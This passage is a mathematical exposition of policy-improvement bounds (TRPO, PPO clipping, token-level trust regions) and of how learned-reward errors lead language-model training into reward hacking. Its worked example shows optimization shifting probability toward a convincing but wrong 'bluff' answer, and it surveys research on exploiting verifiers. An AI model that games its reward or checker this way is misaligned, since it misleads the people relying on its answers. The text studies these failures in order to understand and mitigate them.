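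At $\tilde\pi = \pi$ the surrogate equals the return and has the same gradient, so for small changes the two stay close together. Theorem 1 limits how far they can separate. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in any state, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the largest size of any single action's advantage under $\pi$. Then

$$J(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

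The proof uses a coupling, which draws from two distributions with shared randomness so that the draws agree as often as possible. If the distributions are $\alpha$ apart in total variation, a coupling can make the draws agree with probability $1-\alpha$. Schulman and colleagues compare this to running both policies from the same random seed.

Let $g(s)$ be the expected advantage of the new policy's action in state $s$. The old policy's average advantage is zero, so $g(s)$ equals the average difference between the advantages of the two coupled actions. This difference is zero when the actions agree. The actions disagree with probability at most $\alpha$, and then their advantages differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so $|g(s)| \le 2\alpha\varepsilon$.

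Now let both policies run side by side. With probability at least $(1-\alpha)^t$ they have agreed at every step before time $t$ and are in the same state. Otherwise they may be in different states, where the values of $g$ can differ by up to $4\alpha\varepsilon$. Hence

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[g(s_t)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g(s_t)]\big| \le 4\alpha\varepsilon\,\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big).$$

The discounted sum over time is $4\alpha^2\gamma\varepsilon/[(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))]$, and replacing $1-\gamma(1-\alpha)$ with the smaller $1-\gamma$ gives the theorem. As in the mixture bound, the penalty is quadratic in $\alpha$ because harm requires two disagreements.

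The two papers have different constants. Schulman and colleagues quote the mixture bound with the penalty $2\varepsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is Kakade and Langford's Theorem 4.1 after the same simplification of the denominator. In their own bound, the 2 becomes a 4 because $\varepsilon$ refers to single actions, and a switch between two actions can change the advantage by $2\varepsilon$. The units also differ. In Kakade and Langford's normalized units, $\varepsilon$ is at most $R_{\max}$, but in the ordinary discounted returns that Schulman and colleagues use, it can be as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting that value gives the penalty a third factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their formula for the surrogate has no separate factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because their state weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1.

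Suppose the depot robot raises its probability of sorting from 0.5 to 0.6. The surrogate rises by 0.128 and the penalty is 0.032, so Theorem 1 guarantees a gain of at least 0.096. The mixture bound guarantees only 0.075 for this update, and the actual gain is 0.133. Theorem 1 gives the larger guarantee here because the mixture proof counts a deviation whenever the coin picks the candidate, even if the old policy would have chosen the same action. If the candidate never agreed with the old policy, Theorem 1 would have the larger penalty, by a factor of at least two in the simplified forms.

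### Why the return cannot fall

Since $D_{TV}^2 \le D_{KL}$, the bound also holds with the KL divergence. Define

$$M_\pi(\tilde\pi) = L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - C\,\max_s D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The idealized algorithm computes every advantage of the current policy $\pi_i$ and takes as $\pi_{i+1}$ the policy that maximizes $M_{\pi_i}$. By the theorem, $M_{\pi_i}$ is nowhere above the return. At $\pi_i$ itself the divergence is zero, so $M_{\pi_i}$ touches the return there. It follows that

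$$J(\pi_{i+1}) \;\ge\; M_{\pi_i}(\pi_{i+1}) \;\ge\; M_{\pi_i}(\pi_i) \;=\; J(\pi_i).$$

Statisticians call this a minorize-maximize argument, and it also underlies the expectation-maximization algorithm. Any policy with a higher $M_{\pi_i}$ than the current one is enough, so the maximization need not be perfect. However, $M_{\pi_i}$ must be a valid lower bound, which requires exact advantages and a large enough $C$.

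For the depot robot, $C$ is 3.2. Maximizing $M$ raises the probability of sorting from 0.5 to 0.596, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.063. The return rises by 0.128, from 1.200 to 1.328. The robot then computes new advantages and builds a new lower bound that equals the return at the new policy.

A guaranteed gain is usually harder to obtain than it is for the depot, where the discount factor is 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, $C$ is 39,600. The surrogate can rise by at most $200\alpha$, since no state's expected advantage exceeds $2\alpha\varepsilon$ and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. By Pinsker's inequality, this rise is at most about $141\sqrt{K}$ for an update whose largest KL divergence is $K$, while the penalty is $39{,}600K$. The penalty is larger once $K$ exceeds 0.000013 nats, so no update above that size can have a guaranteed gain.

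### From the theorem to a working algorithm

In all their experiments, Schulman and colleagues used a limit of $\delta = 0.01$ nats, nearly 800 times that figure, and $\gamma = 0.99$. They changed the problem in three ways to reach this limit.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" replaces the penalty with a constraint, maximizing the surrogate subject to a KL divergence of at most $\delta$. Keeping the penalty with a smaller coefficient was another option, but the paper found it hard to choose one that worked reliably. In its tests on simulated robots, the natural policy gradient, an older method that amounts to using a fixed coefficient, did well on the two easier problems but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, even with the best of the step sizes tried.

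TRPO also replaces the maximum divergence over states with the average over the states that the old policy visits. The maximum requires a separate constraint for every state and cannot be estimated from samples. There is little evidence that the average is an adequate substitute. In the paper's experiments, the version with the maximum could be run only on balancing a pole on a cart, using a linear policy with six parameters, and it learned somewhat more slowly than the version with the average.

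Finally, the practical algorithm replaces exact advantages with estimates from samples. It runs the old policy, records the discounted reward that followed each action, and weights each record by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If a simulator can return to an earlier state, the algorithm can instead try several actions from that state with the same random numbers, which gives much less noisy estimates but needs many more simulated steps. Schulman and colleagues write that Kakade and Langford's treatment of estimation error would carry over, but omit it for simplicity.

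The algorithm solves the optimization approximately, treating the surrogate as linear and the divergence as quadratic in the network's parameters. It computes the best step under those approximations, then shortens the step until the estimated surrogate improves and the measured divergence is within the limit. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took a step that made the policy much worse. The check uses the old policy's data, so the algorithm adopts the new policy without first measuring its return.

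### The worst case for a constrained update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a bound for the average divergence, which is much closer to what TRPO really limits. Write $\bar\varepsilon = \max_s |g(s)|$ for the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state. Then

$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \frac{2\gamma\bar\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big]\right),$$

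where $D_{TV}(s)$ is the distance between the two policies' action distributions in state $s$.

To apply this to a constrained update, note that the constraint always permits staying at the old policy, whose policy advantage is zero. The best permitted policy therefore has a policy advantage of at least zero, and only the penalty remains. If the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, the average total variation is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, which gives

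$$J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i) \;\ge\; -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\bar\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Achiam and colleagues put the new policy first in the divergence, while TRPO puts the old policy first. The result holds for either order because total variation is symmetric.

The result limits the loss from a single update but does not guarantee a gain. For common settings, the limit is too large to be informative. The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and advantages of at most 1 in absolute value. The assumption about advantages favors the bound, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ they could approach 100.

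| | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible return | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Penalty coefficient $C$ | 8 | 360 | 39,600 |
| Permitted loss, KL at most 0.01 in every state | 0.08 | 3.6 | 396 |
| Permitted loss, average KL at most 0.01 | 0.28 | 12.7 | 1,400 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem allows a loss of about 1,400, but the return cannot exceed 100, so the theorem rules out no possible loss. Limiting the policy change at every state would still be too weak at this $\gamma$, although at $\gamma = 0.9$ it would rule out losses above 3.6.

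Limiting the average KL divergence gives a weaker bound than limiting it in every state, because the average can stay small despite a large change in a rare state. If the old policy spends 0.1% of its time in some state, the new policy can differ there by 10 nats and still meet an average limit of 0.01. The bound must allow for changes elsewhere that send the new policy to that state far more often. The permitted loss also falls more slowly as the limit shrinks. With $\bar\varepsilon$ held fixed, a limit 100 times smaller reduces the permitted loss by a factor of 10, compared with 100 if the limit applies in every state.

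Achiam and colleagues also give an update that guarantees improvement, with a penalty proportional to the square root of the average divergence. Like Schulman and colleagues, they expected its steps to be too small for practical use when the discount factor is close to 1, so they replaced the penalty with a constraint. They report that, on the problems people have tried, every trust region step usually improves the return. The theorem does not explain this observation at these settings.

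### Why clipping does not enforce a trust region

Most developers of language models use neither version of TRPO. They use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and other colleagues introduced in 2017 as a cheaper successor, or a relative such as GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same prompt. PPO has no divergence constraint. For each sampled action it computes the ratio $r = \tilde\pi(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$ and maximizes the average of

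$$\min\big(r\hat A,\; \text{clip}(r,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A\big),$$

where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage, clip cuts $r$ off at the ends of the interval, and $c$ is often 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, making it more probable still no longer raises the objective. The same holds for a bad action once its probability has dropped by 20%.

A clipped sample contributes no gradient, but gradients from other samples can still push its ratio farther out of range, because all samples share the network's parameters. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that this happens whenever the overall gradient points in a similar direction to the one the clipped sample would contribute without clipping. In a million samples from standard control tasks, they found this condition in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Although the clipping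 range ended at 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task.

Even if the sampled ratio stayed inside the range, the KL divergence between the old and new policies could still be unbounded. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an update changes these to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the first action is sampled, its ratio is exactly 1, which shows no change, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen in any problem with three or more actions, and with the Gaussian policies common in robot control.

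The ratio is still related to the distance in the theorem, because the total variation in a state is half the average of $|r-1|$ over the old policy's actions. PPO in effect tests $|r-1|$ for one sampled action instead of the average. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one sample is an especially poor guide for language models, whose vocabularies contain many improbable tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although the probability changes by less than 0.01. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is within the range PPO allows, even though its probability changes by 0.19.

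In *OR Else*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) replaced the abrupt cut-off of clipping with a loss that levels off smoothly once a token's probability has moved far enough. They trained a language model with a billion parameters, using three random seeds per method. In the runs that scored responses against each other in pairs, the policy moved much farther from the one that had generated the data than in the runs with a learned value function, and the smooth loss did not consistently reduce that distance. The experiment is small, but the result fits their general point that clipping limits neither the optimizer's step nor the KL divergence, and so does not limit how far the policy moves over many updates.

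Wang and colleagues propose reversing the gradient when the policy has moved too far, so that the objective pulls it back. They use the KL divergence instead of the ratio to decide when to do this. The method restores a link to the TRPO theorem, and it learned faster than PPO in their tests.

### When a whole response is one action

In the response-level formulation, policy updates do not change the distribution of states, so the surrogate equals the return exactly and the penalty disappears. The formula for $C$ gives the same result, since an episode that ends after one action corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, which makes $C$ zero. Any update that raises the surrogate therefore raises the return by the same amount, however far the policy moves.

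That makes a trust region unnecessary only if the surrogate is known exactly. In practice, developers estimate it from the old policy's responses, weighting each one by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 300 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the product is about 2 million. A few responses with weights this large would dominate the estimate.

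The token-level formulation avoids the product. For responses of up to $T$ tokens and no discounting, Qi and colleagues use a surrogate that adds up the changes at the separate tokens:

$$L'_\pi(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[R(y)\sum_t (r_t - 1)\Big].$$

This estimates the gain in return, and each term ignores how the later tokens change. The penalty is the price of leaving those changes out. A change at token $t$ contributes at most $2D$, where $D$ is the largest total variation at any token, and the distribution over the remaining text changes by at most $2(T-t)D$. Multiplying these, summing over $t$ and including the largest absolute reward $\xi$ gives

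$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; L'_\pi(\tilde\pi) - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2.$$

The penalty is zero when $T = 1$, as in the response-level formulation. For longer responses, it grows with the square of the length, and this quadratic dependence replaces the $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ factor in the discounted bound.

The bound can guarantee an improvement only if $D$ is below $1/(T-1)$, because the surrogate gain cannot exceed $2\xi TD$. For a 300-token response, the total variation must be below 0.0033 at every token. In several experiments, Qi and colleagues set their threshold at 0.2 and allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens, for which the limit would be 0.00006.

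They also prove a version with the penalty $4\xi\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the sum of the total variations at each token, averaged over the old policy's responses. They describe this version as tighter for long responses because it has no factor of $T^2$. The penalty can be much smaller when an update changes only a few tokens. But the surrogate gain is at most $2\xi\bar D$, so subtracting $4\xi\bar D$ always leaves zero or less, which means this version can limit a loss but never guarantee an improvement.

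Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, extend the guarantee in another direction, to a family of divergences that includes KL. Any member qualifies if it is always at least some positive constant times the squared total variation. Their theorem keeps the discounted form, with its factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it does not cover the undiscounted setting. It also requires a limit in every state, whereas their algorithm clips according to estimates based on sampled tokens. (They print the TRPO penalty with the original constant of 4. Qi and colleagues print 2 when they restate the discounted theorem, which does not follow from the coupling proof.)

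### What the token-level experiments found

Qi and colleagues' algorithm, DPPO, replaces PPO's test on the ratio with a test on an estimate of the divergence. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, DPPO drops the gradient for updates that would move the token's probability farther from its old value. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. It handles the tokens at 0.0001 and 0.99 correctly, but it is only a lower bound on the total variation. In the three-action example it would be zero, although the true distance is 0.2. Because DPPO drops gradients, as clipping does, other samples can still push a token past the threshold.

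Even so, the cruder form of control seems to matter in practice. Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach a perfect score. DPPO nearly reached one, but methods with no trust region eventually collapsed, despite very small learning rates. The instability came from at most 0.5% of updates, those that cut the probability of a token in a poorly scored response by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates stabilized training.

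Whether training collapsed also depended on which policy was treated as the old one. Language model developers often generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. In the theorem, the old policy is the one that produced the data. When Qi and colleagues measured the divergence from the training program's recomputed probabilities instead of the generating program's, a previously stable run collapsed.

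The bound uses the same limit for every token, but Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that position matters. In their version, the penalty for a change at token $t$ is proportional to $T-t$, the number of tokens still to come. In a 300-token response, the penalty for a change at the first token is 299 times the penalty for the same change at the second-to-last. A change at the last token incurs no penalty because no later text depends on it.

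Their algorithm therefore sets stricter limits near the start of a response and looser ones near the end. It also caps the average divergence over the text so far, so if a response has already diverged, later tokens can diverge less. If every token has the limit $\delta$ and the cap on the average is $\delta_b$, the penalty becomes $2\xi T(T-1)\,\delta\,\delta_b$. On recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the method had the best average score of those they compared at every model size they tried. Those scores measure the final models, not whether each update raised the return. Setting the cap at half the token limit halves the penalty, but the penalty still grows with $T(T-1)$, so making responses about 1.4 times as long would cancel the reduction.

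## What changes when the reward is learned

The bounds in the last two sections hold for any reward function, so each update has one set of bounds for the learned reward $\hat R$ and another for the true reward $R$. The algorithm can compute only the bounds for $\hat R$. One property of advantages connects the two sets.

### Splitting the advantage

A return is a weighted sum of rewards. If a reward function is the sum of two others, its return under any policy is therefore the sum of their returns, and the same holds for values, action values and advantages. The learned reward is the true reward plus the reward error, $\hat R = R + e$, so

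$$A^{\hat R}_\pi(s,a) = A^{R}_\pi(s,a) + A^{e}_\pi(s,a).$$

Averaging over the candidate's actions and the current policy's states gives the same relation for policy advantages:

$$\mathbb{A}^{R}_\pi(\pi') = \mathbb{A}^{\hat R}_\pi(\pi') - \mathbb{A}^{e}_\pi(\pi').$$

The last term is the policy advantage that the candidate would have if the error were the reward. It is positive when the candidate shifts towards actions that the learned reward overrates or that lead to overrated states.

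In the depot example, the learned reward's only error is an extra 4 for returning from the yard. Fetching leads to the yard, so it has an advantage of +0.8 under $e$ alone. Adding this to its true advantage of −0.4 gives a learned advantage of +0.4. For the candidate that always fetches, the policy advantage is −0.32 under the true reward, +0.64 under $e$, and +0.32 under the learned reward.

### Why a smaller step does not help

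We can now apply the mixture bound to the true reward and substitute the decomposition:

$$J_R(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J_R(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}^{\hat R} - \mathbb{A}^{e} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the mixture bound's $\varepsilon$, computed with the true reward. The learned policy advantage contributes a term proportional to $\alpha$, and so does the reward error. Only the penalty for visiting unfamiliar states is proportional to $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small. Reducing the step makes that penalty negligible, but it shrinks the learned gain and the reward-error term by the same factor. If the error term is larger at $\alpha = 0.5$, it is still larger at $\alpha = 0.001$.

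Kakade and Langford point out that the slope of the return at $\alpha = 0$ is $\mathbb{A}/(1-\gamma)$. The slope of the true return is $(\mathbb{A}^{\hat R} - \mathbb{A}^{e})/(1-\gamma)$, so its sign depends on the candidate policy and the reward error but not on the step size.

The theorem can even guarantee a loss. It holds for every reward function, including $-R$, which reverses the sign of every advantage. Applying it to $-R$ and multiplying by −1 gives an upper bound:

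$$J_R(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J_R(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}^{R} + \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

If the true policy advantage is negative, the right side is negative for every small enough step. The true return must then fall whenever

$$\alpha < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,|\mathbb{A}^{R}|}{\gamma\,(2\varepsilon_R - |\mathbb{A}^{R}|)}.$$

For the robot that moves towards always fetching, $\varepsilon_R$ is 0.4, and a loss is certain for any step size $\alpha$ below the limit of 0.67. Conservative policy iteration's step of 0.004 is in this range. At $\alpha = 0.2$, which raises the probability of fetching from 0.5 to 0.6, the formula guarantees a loss of at least 0.075, and the actual loss is 0.123. Above 0.67 the theorem does not rule out a gain, though there is none in this example.

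The same argument works for updates that are not mixtures. Achiam and colleagues proved bounds in both directions, for the return and for any cost function that the designers want to limit. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the upper bound, under which the cost can rise by at most the policy advantage computed from the cost, plus a penalty that depends on the KL divergence. Replacing the cost with the true reward gives an upper limit on how much the true return can rise.

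For TRPO with a small divergence limit $\delta$, the change in the true return is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$. The constant of proportionality depends on the current policy and on the gradients of the learned and true returns. Dividing $\delta$ by four roughly halves the change, whether it is a gain or a loss.

### How accurate the reward would have to be

Suppose the designers know that the reward error is never larger than $\eta$ in absolute value, for any state and action. The true gain of an update is the learned gain minus the change in the error's return. That change is

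$$J_e(\pi') - J_e(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d_{\pi'}(s,a) - d_\pi(s,a)\big)\,e(s,a).$$

The absolute differences between two occupancy measures add up to at most 2, so an update changes the gap between the learned and true returns by at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Any update that raises the learned return by more than this also raises the true return.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, derive the corresponding margin for language models without discounting. For responses of up to $H$ tokens,

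$$J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\hat R}(\pi') - J_{\hat R}(\pi) - 2H\eta.$$

They need the factor $H$ because their method gives every token its own reward, extracted from a model trained on demonstrations. With their maximum length of 1,024 tokens and an error of 0.001 per token, the learned gain must exceed 2.05. If the reward arrives only with the last token, as in most training on human preferences, the error counts once per response and the learned gain only has to exceed $2\eta$.

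Small updates rarely gain that much, but the margin can shrink with the step as well. Under the error alone, action values lie between $-\eta/(1-\gamma)$ and $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. If $\bar D$ is the average total variation between the candidate and the current policy over the states that the current policy visits, the error's policy advantage is at most $2\eta\bar D/(1-\gamma)$. The true policy advantage is therefore positive whenever

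$$\mathbb{A}^{\hat R}_\pi(\pi') > \frac{2\eta\bar D}{1-\gamma}.$$

This condition does not depend on the step size $\alpha$. If a candidate passes, a small enough step towards it raises the true return. If it fails, the bound does not guarantee improvement at any step size. Conservative policy iteration could add the condition to its stopping test and halt once the candidate's advantage under the learned reward is too small to pass. The candidate that always fetches fails, because its learned policy advantage is 0.32 and the threshold is 6.4.

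In practice, a trustworthy $\eta$ is hard to find. The same difficulty arises in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agent estimates returns partly from a learned model of its environment and the bound subtracts twice the largest error in those estimates. The paper concludes that it cannot guarantee monotonic improvement, because its warning signal is not a calibrated upper limit on the model's error. A reward model tested on sampled comparisons has the same problem, since its average accuracy can be good even if its error on some response is large. Li and colleagues measured win rates against the starting model, which show that the policies improved but not that the errors were small enough for their inequality to apply.

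### Errors that change nothing

Some reward errors don't change advantages, although the uniform bound treats every error as potentially harmful. In the simplest case, the learned reward is too high by the same constant in every state and for every action, which raises every policy's return equally and leaves every advantage unchanged. In the response-level formulation, this constant can differ between prompts, and comparisons don't determine it.

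Adding a constant to the reward at each step can matter when episodes vary in length, because a bonus for every token favours long responses and a penalty favours short ones. Li and colleagues met a related problem when they used the log-probability of each token as its reward. Log-probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens can only lower the total. They counteracted this by subtracting the token's log-probability under an earlier checkpoint of the model. Without the subtraction, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark was 49.8% instead of 60.6%.

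A larger family of harmless errors is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential, and let the error be

$$e(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When $e$ is summed along a trajectory with discounting, the positive $\Phi$ term for entering each state cancels the negative term for leaving it. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no policy can influence the starting state, so the advantages under $e$ are all zero.

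The robot's reward error of +4 for returning from the yard would fit this pattern if the judges had also marked fetching down by 2. The potential would then be −4 in the yard and 0 at the bench, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the discounted bonus for returning would cancel the earlier deduction for fetching. The robot would learn to sort, even though the learned reward would contain more errors than before.

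A learned reward that adds credit for reaching a useful state, but does not subtract it when the agent leaves, can change which policy is best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a common state, an instrumental goal that is useful only for reaching the terminal goal, and a terminal goal with a large reward $M$. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent spends a very long time in the common state. If the learned reward gives the agent $M/20$ for every step at the instrumental goal, the best policy under that reward stays there and never reaches the terminal goal. Shaping with a positive potential would not create this incentive, because it slightly reduces the reward for each step the agent stays in the same state.

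Harmless errors also complicate measurement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the signed proxy gap as the learned return minus the true return, which is the return of $e$, and warns that the gap changes with the units and zero point of the learned reward. Subtracting the initial policy's gap removes the effect of constants and potential-based shaping, which add the same amount to every policy's return, but it does not correct for rescaling. If the learned reward is twice the true one, the gap widens as the policy improves, even though the learned reward ranks every pair of policies correctly. The paper therefore recommends reporting both returns separately.

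### Three responses to one prompt

An accurate reward model can still mislead an optimizer. For example, a language model might have three possible responses to a prompt: an adequate answer, a good answer, and a wrong answer that sounds convincing.

| Response | Learned reward | True reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.900 |
| Good | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.099 |
| Bluff | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

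The reward model gives the wrong reward only for the bluff, which the initial policy produces once in a thousand responses. Over the initial policy's responses, the average error is 0.0008 and the correlation between learned and true rewards is 0.91. The policy's average reward is 0.520 under the learned reward and 0.519 under the true one.

The greedy candidate policy in conservative policy iteration always bluffs. Its policy advantage is +0.380 under the learned reward and −0.419 under the true one. The difference, 0.799, is the policy advantage of the reward error, and it is about a thousand times the average error. Each response is a single action here, so the penalty term is zero. For any step size $\alpha$, the update therefore raises the learned return by exactly $0.380\alpha$ and lowers the true return by exactly $0.419\alpha$.

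A more gradual update increases the probability of all responses with high learned rewards:

$$\pi_{\text{next}}(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{\hat R(y)}.$$

This policy maximizes the expected learned reward minus its KL divergence from the previous policy, so it resembles the penalized form of TRPO with the arguments of the divergence reversed. Each update multiplies the odds of the good answer against the adequate one by 1.22, and the odds of the bluff against the adequate one by 1.49. After $k$ updates, the probability of each answer $y$ is proportional to its initial probability times $e^{k\hat R(y)}$, which gives the following results.

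| Updates | Probability of good answer | Probability of bluff | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 51.7% | 5.8% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 60.4% | 12.3% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 58.2% | 32.1% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 39.1% | 58.6% | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 19.6% | 79.9% | 0.86 | 0.22 |

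The learned return rises with every update, as a monotonic improvement theorem guarantees. The true return rises at first because the good answer starts out 99 times as likely as the bluff and gains most of the probability that the adequate answer loses. It peaks at 0.58 after 12 or 13 updates and is below its starting value from the 19th update on. Each update moves the policy by less than 0.01 nats, the limit Schulman and colleagues used in their experiments.

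For this family of policies, the slope of the true return is the covariance between the learned and true rewards under the current policy. That covariance starts positive and becomes negative between the 12th and 13th updates. The reward model stays the same throughout, but as bluffs become common, its single mistake accounts for a growing share of the variation in learned scores.

The example meets at least two of the definitions researchers have given for reward hacking, the exploitation of a faulty reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a correlated proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Here the proxy's optimal policy always bluffs and has a true return of 0.1, compared with 0.52 at the start. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues called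 a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, as happens here with the policies after 15 and 20 updates.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out when training produces such a pair if the reward comes from an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer. The proportion of correct answers is the acceptance rate times $1-h$, where $h$ is the share of accepted answers that merely exploit the checker. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 55%. Correctness still rises, from 45% to 46.75%, if $h$ grows from 10% to 15%, but it falls to 44% if $h$ grows to 20%. So a growing share of exploits does not by itself mean that the true reward is falling.

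*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization against the proxy gets stronger. The table fits this pattern, but repeated exponential updates do not always follow it. Suppose a fourth response has a learned reward of 1.1, a true reward of 1 and an initial probability of one in a hundred million. The true return would then fall as the bluff gains probability and recover later, reaching 0.99 after 80 updates.

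### When the advantage has the wrong sign

The sign of a response's advantage determines whether an update makes the response more or less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that wrong signs often cause reward hacking. They show that, to first order and considering one response in isolation, a gradient step changes the response's log-probability by the product of the step size, the advantage and a non-negative quantity.

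In the three-response example, only the bluff's learned advantage starts with the wrong sign. But each advantage is measured against the policy's average reward, so an error in one response's reward also changes the advantages of the others. After 18 updates, the average learned reward has passed 0.7, and the good answer's learned advantage turns negative, although its learned reward is exactly right and its true advantage is still positive. The next updates so make the best response less likely.

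Ono and colleagues try to identify unreliable signs by calculating how much the reward model would have to change to reverse them. A typical reward model computes a list of numerical features for a response and multiplies them by learned weights. If $h_j$ is the feature vector of response $j$ and $\bar h$ is the average over a group of responses to the same prompt, the smallest change in the weights that can reverse the sign is

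$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

The method multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is an assumed amount of uncertainty in the weights. With an advantage of 0.2 and a feature distance of 4, $\Delta_j$ is 0.05, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 reduces the advantage to 60% of its original value. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\Delta_j$, the multiplier is negative, which reverses the update.

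Policies trained this way usually had a higher win rate than the alternatives under a gold reward on two standard tasks, summarization and instruction following. However, the calculation measures how sensitive the sign of a learned advantage is, not whether the sign is correct. If the judges consistently prefer bluffs, the learned advantage of bluffing can be wrong and very hard to reverse.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

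Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward errors have little effect on training and others even speed it up, depending on the initial policy and the algorithm. They analyse policy gradient, which changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected learned reward fastest. Their theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and very small steps. It also assumes that the probability of each response is proportional to the exponential of its logit, a score that is a linear function of the parameters.

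If the responses share no features, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,A^{\hat R}_\pi(y).$$

The logit of a rare response therefore changes slowly even if the response has a large learned advantage. The exponential update in the last example instead adds $\hat R(y)$ to the logit whether the response is common or rare. With policy gradient, the logit of the good answer initially rises 47 times as fast as that of the bluff. After about 300 steps at a learning rate of 1, the good answer has a probability of 99%, the bluff about 0.04%, and the true return is 0.70. The bluff's learned advantage is still positive, so the policy eventually switches to bluffing, but only after tens of thousands of steps. The same reward model error therefore does harm from the first step with the greedy mixture, after a dozen updates with the exponential rule, and much later with policy gradient.

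Shang and colleagues prove more generally that if the learned and true rewards differ only on responses with a low enough initial probability, training on either reward gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. The required probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee covers only a short period. For the bluff, it keeps the two policies within a total variation distance of 0.05 for only about half a step at a learning rate of 1, although the error stays benign for much longer.

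A wrong score is also harmless if it is still below the policy's initial average. If the average is 0.52, a poor response becomes less likely whether the reward model gives it 0.1 or 0.3. The exceptions are when the underrated response is actually the best one, or when a response shares features with highly rated ones and gains probability along with them.

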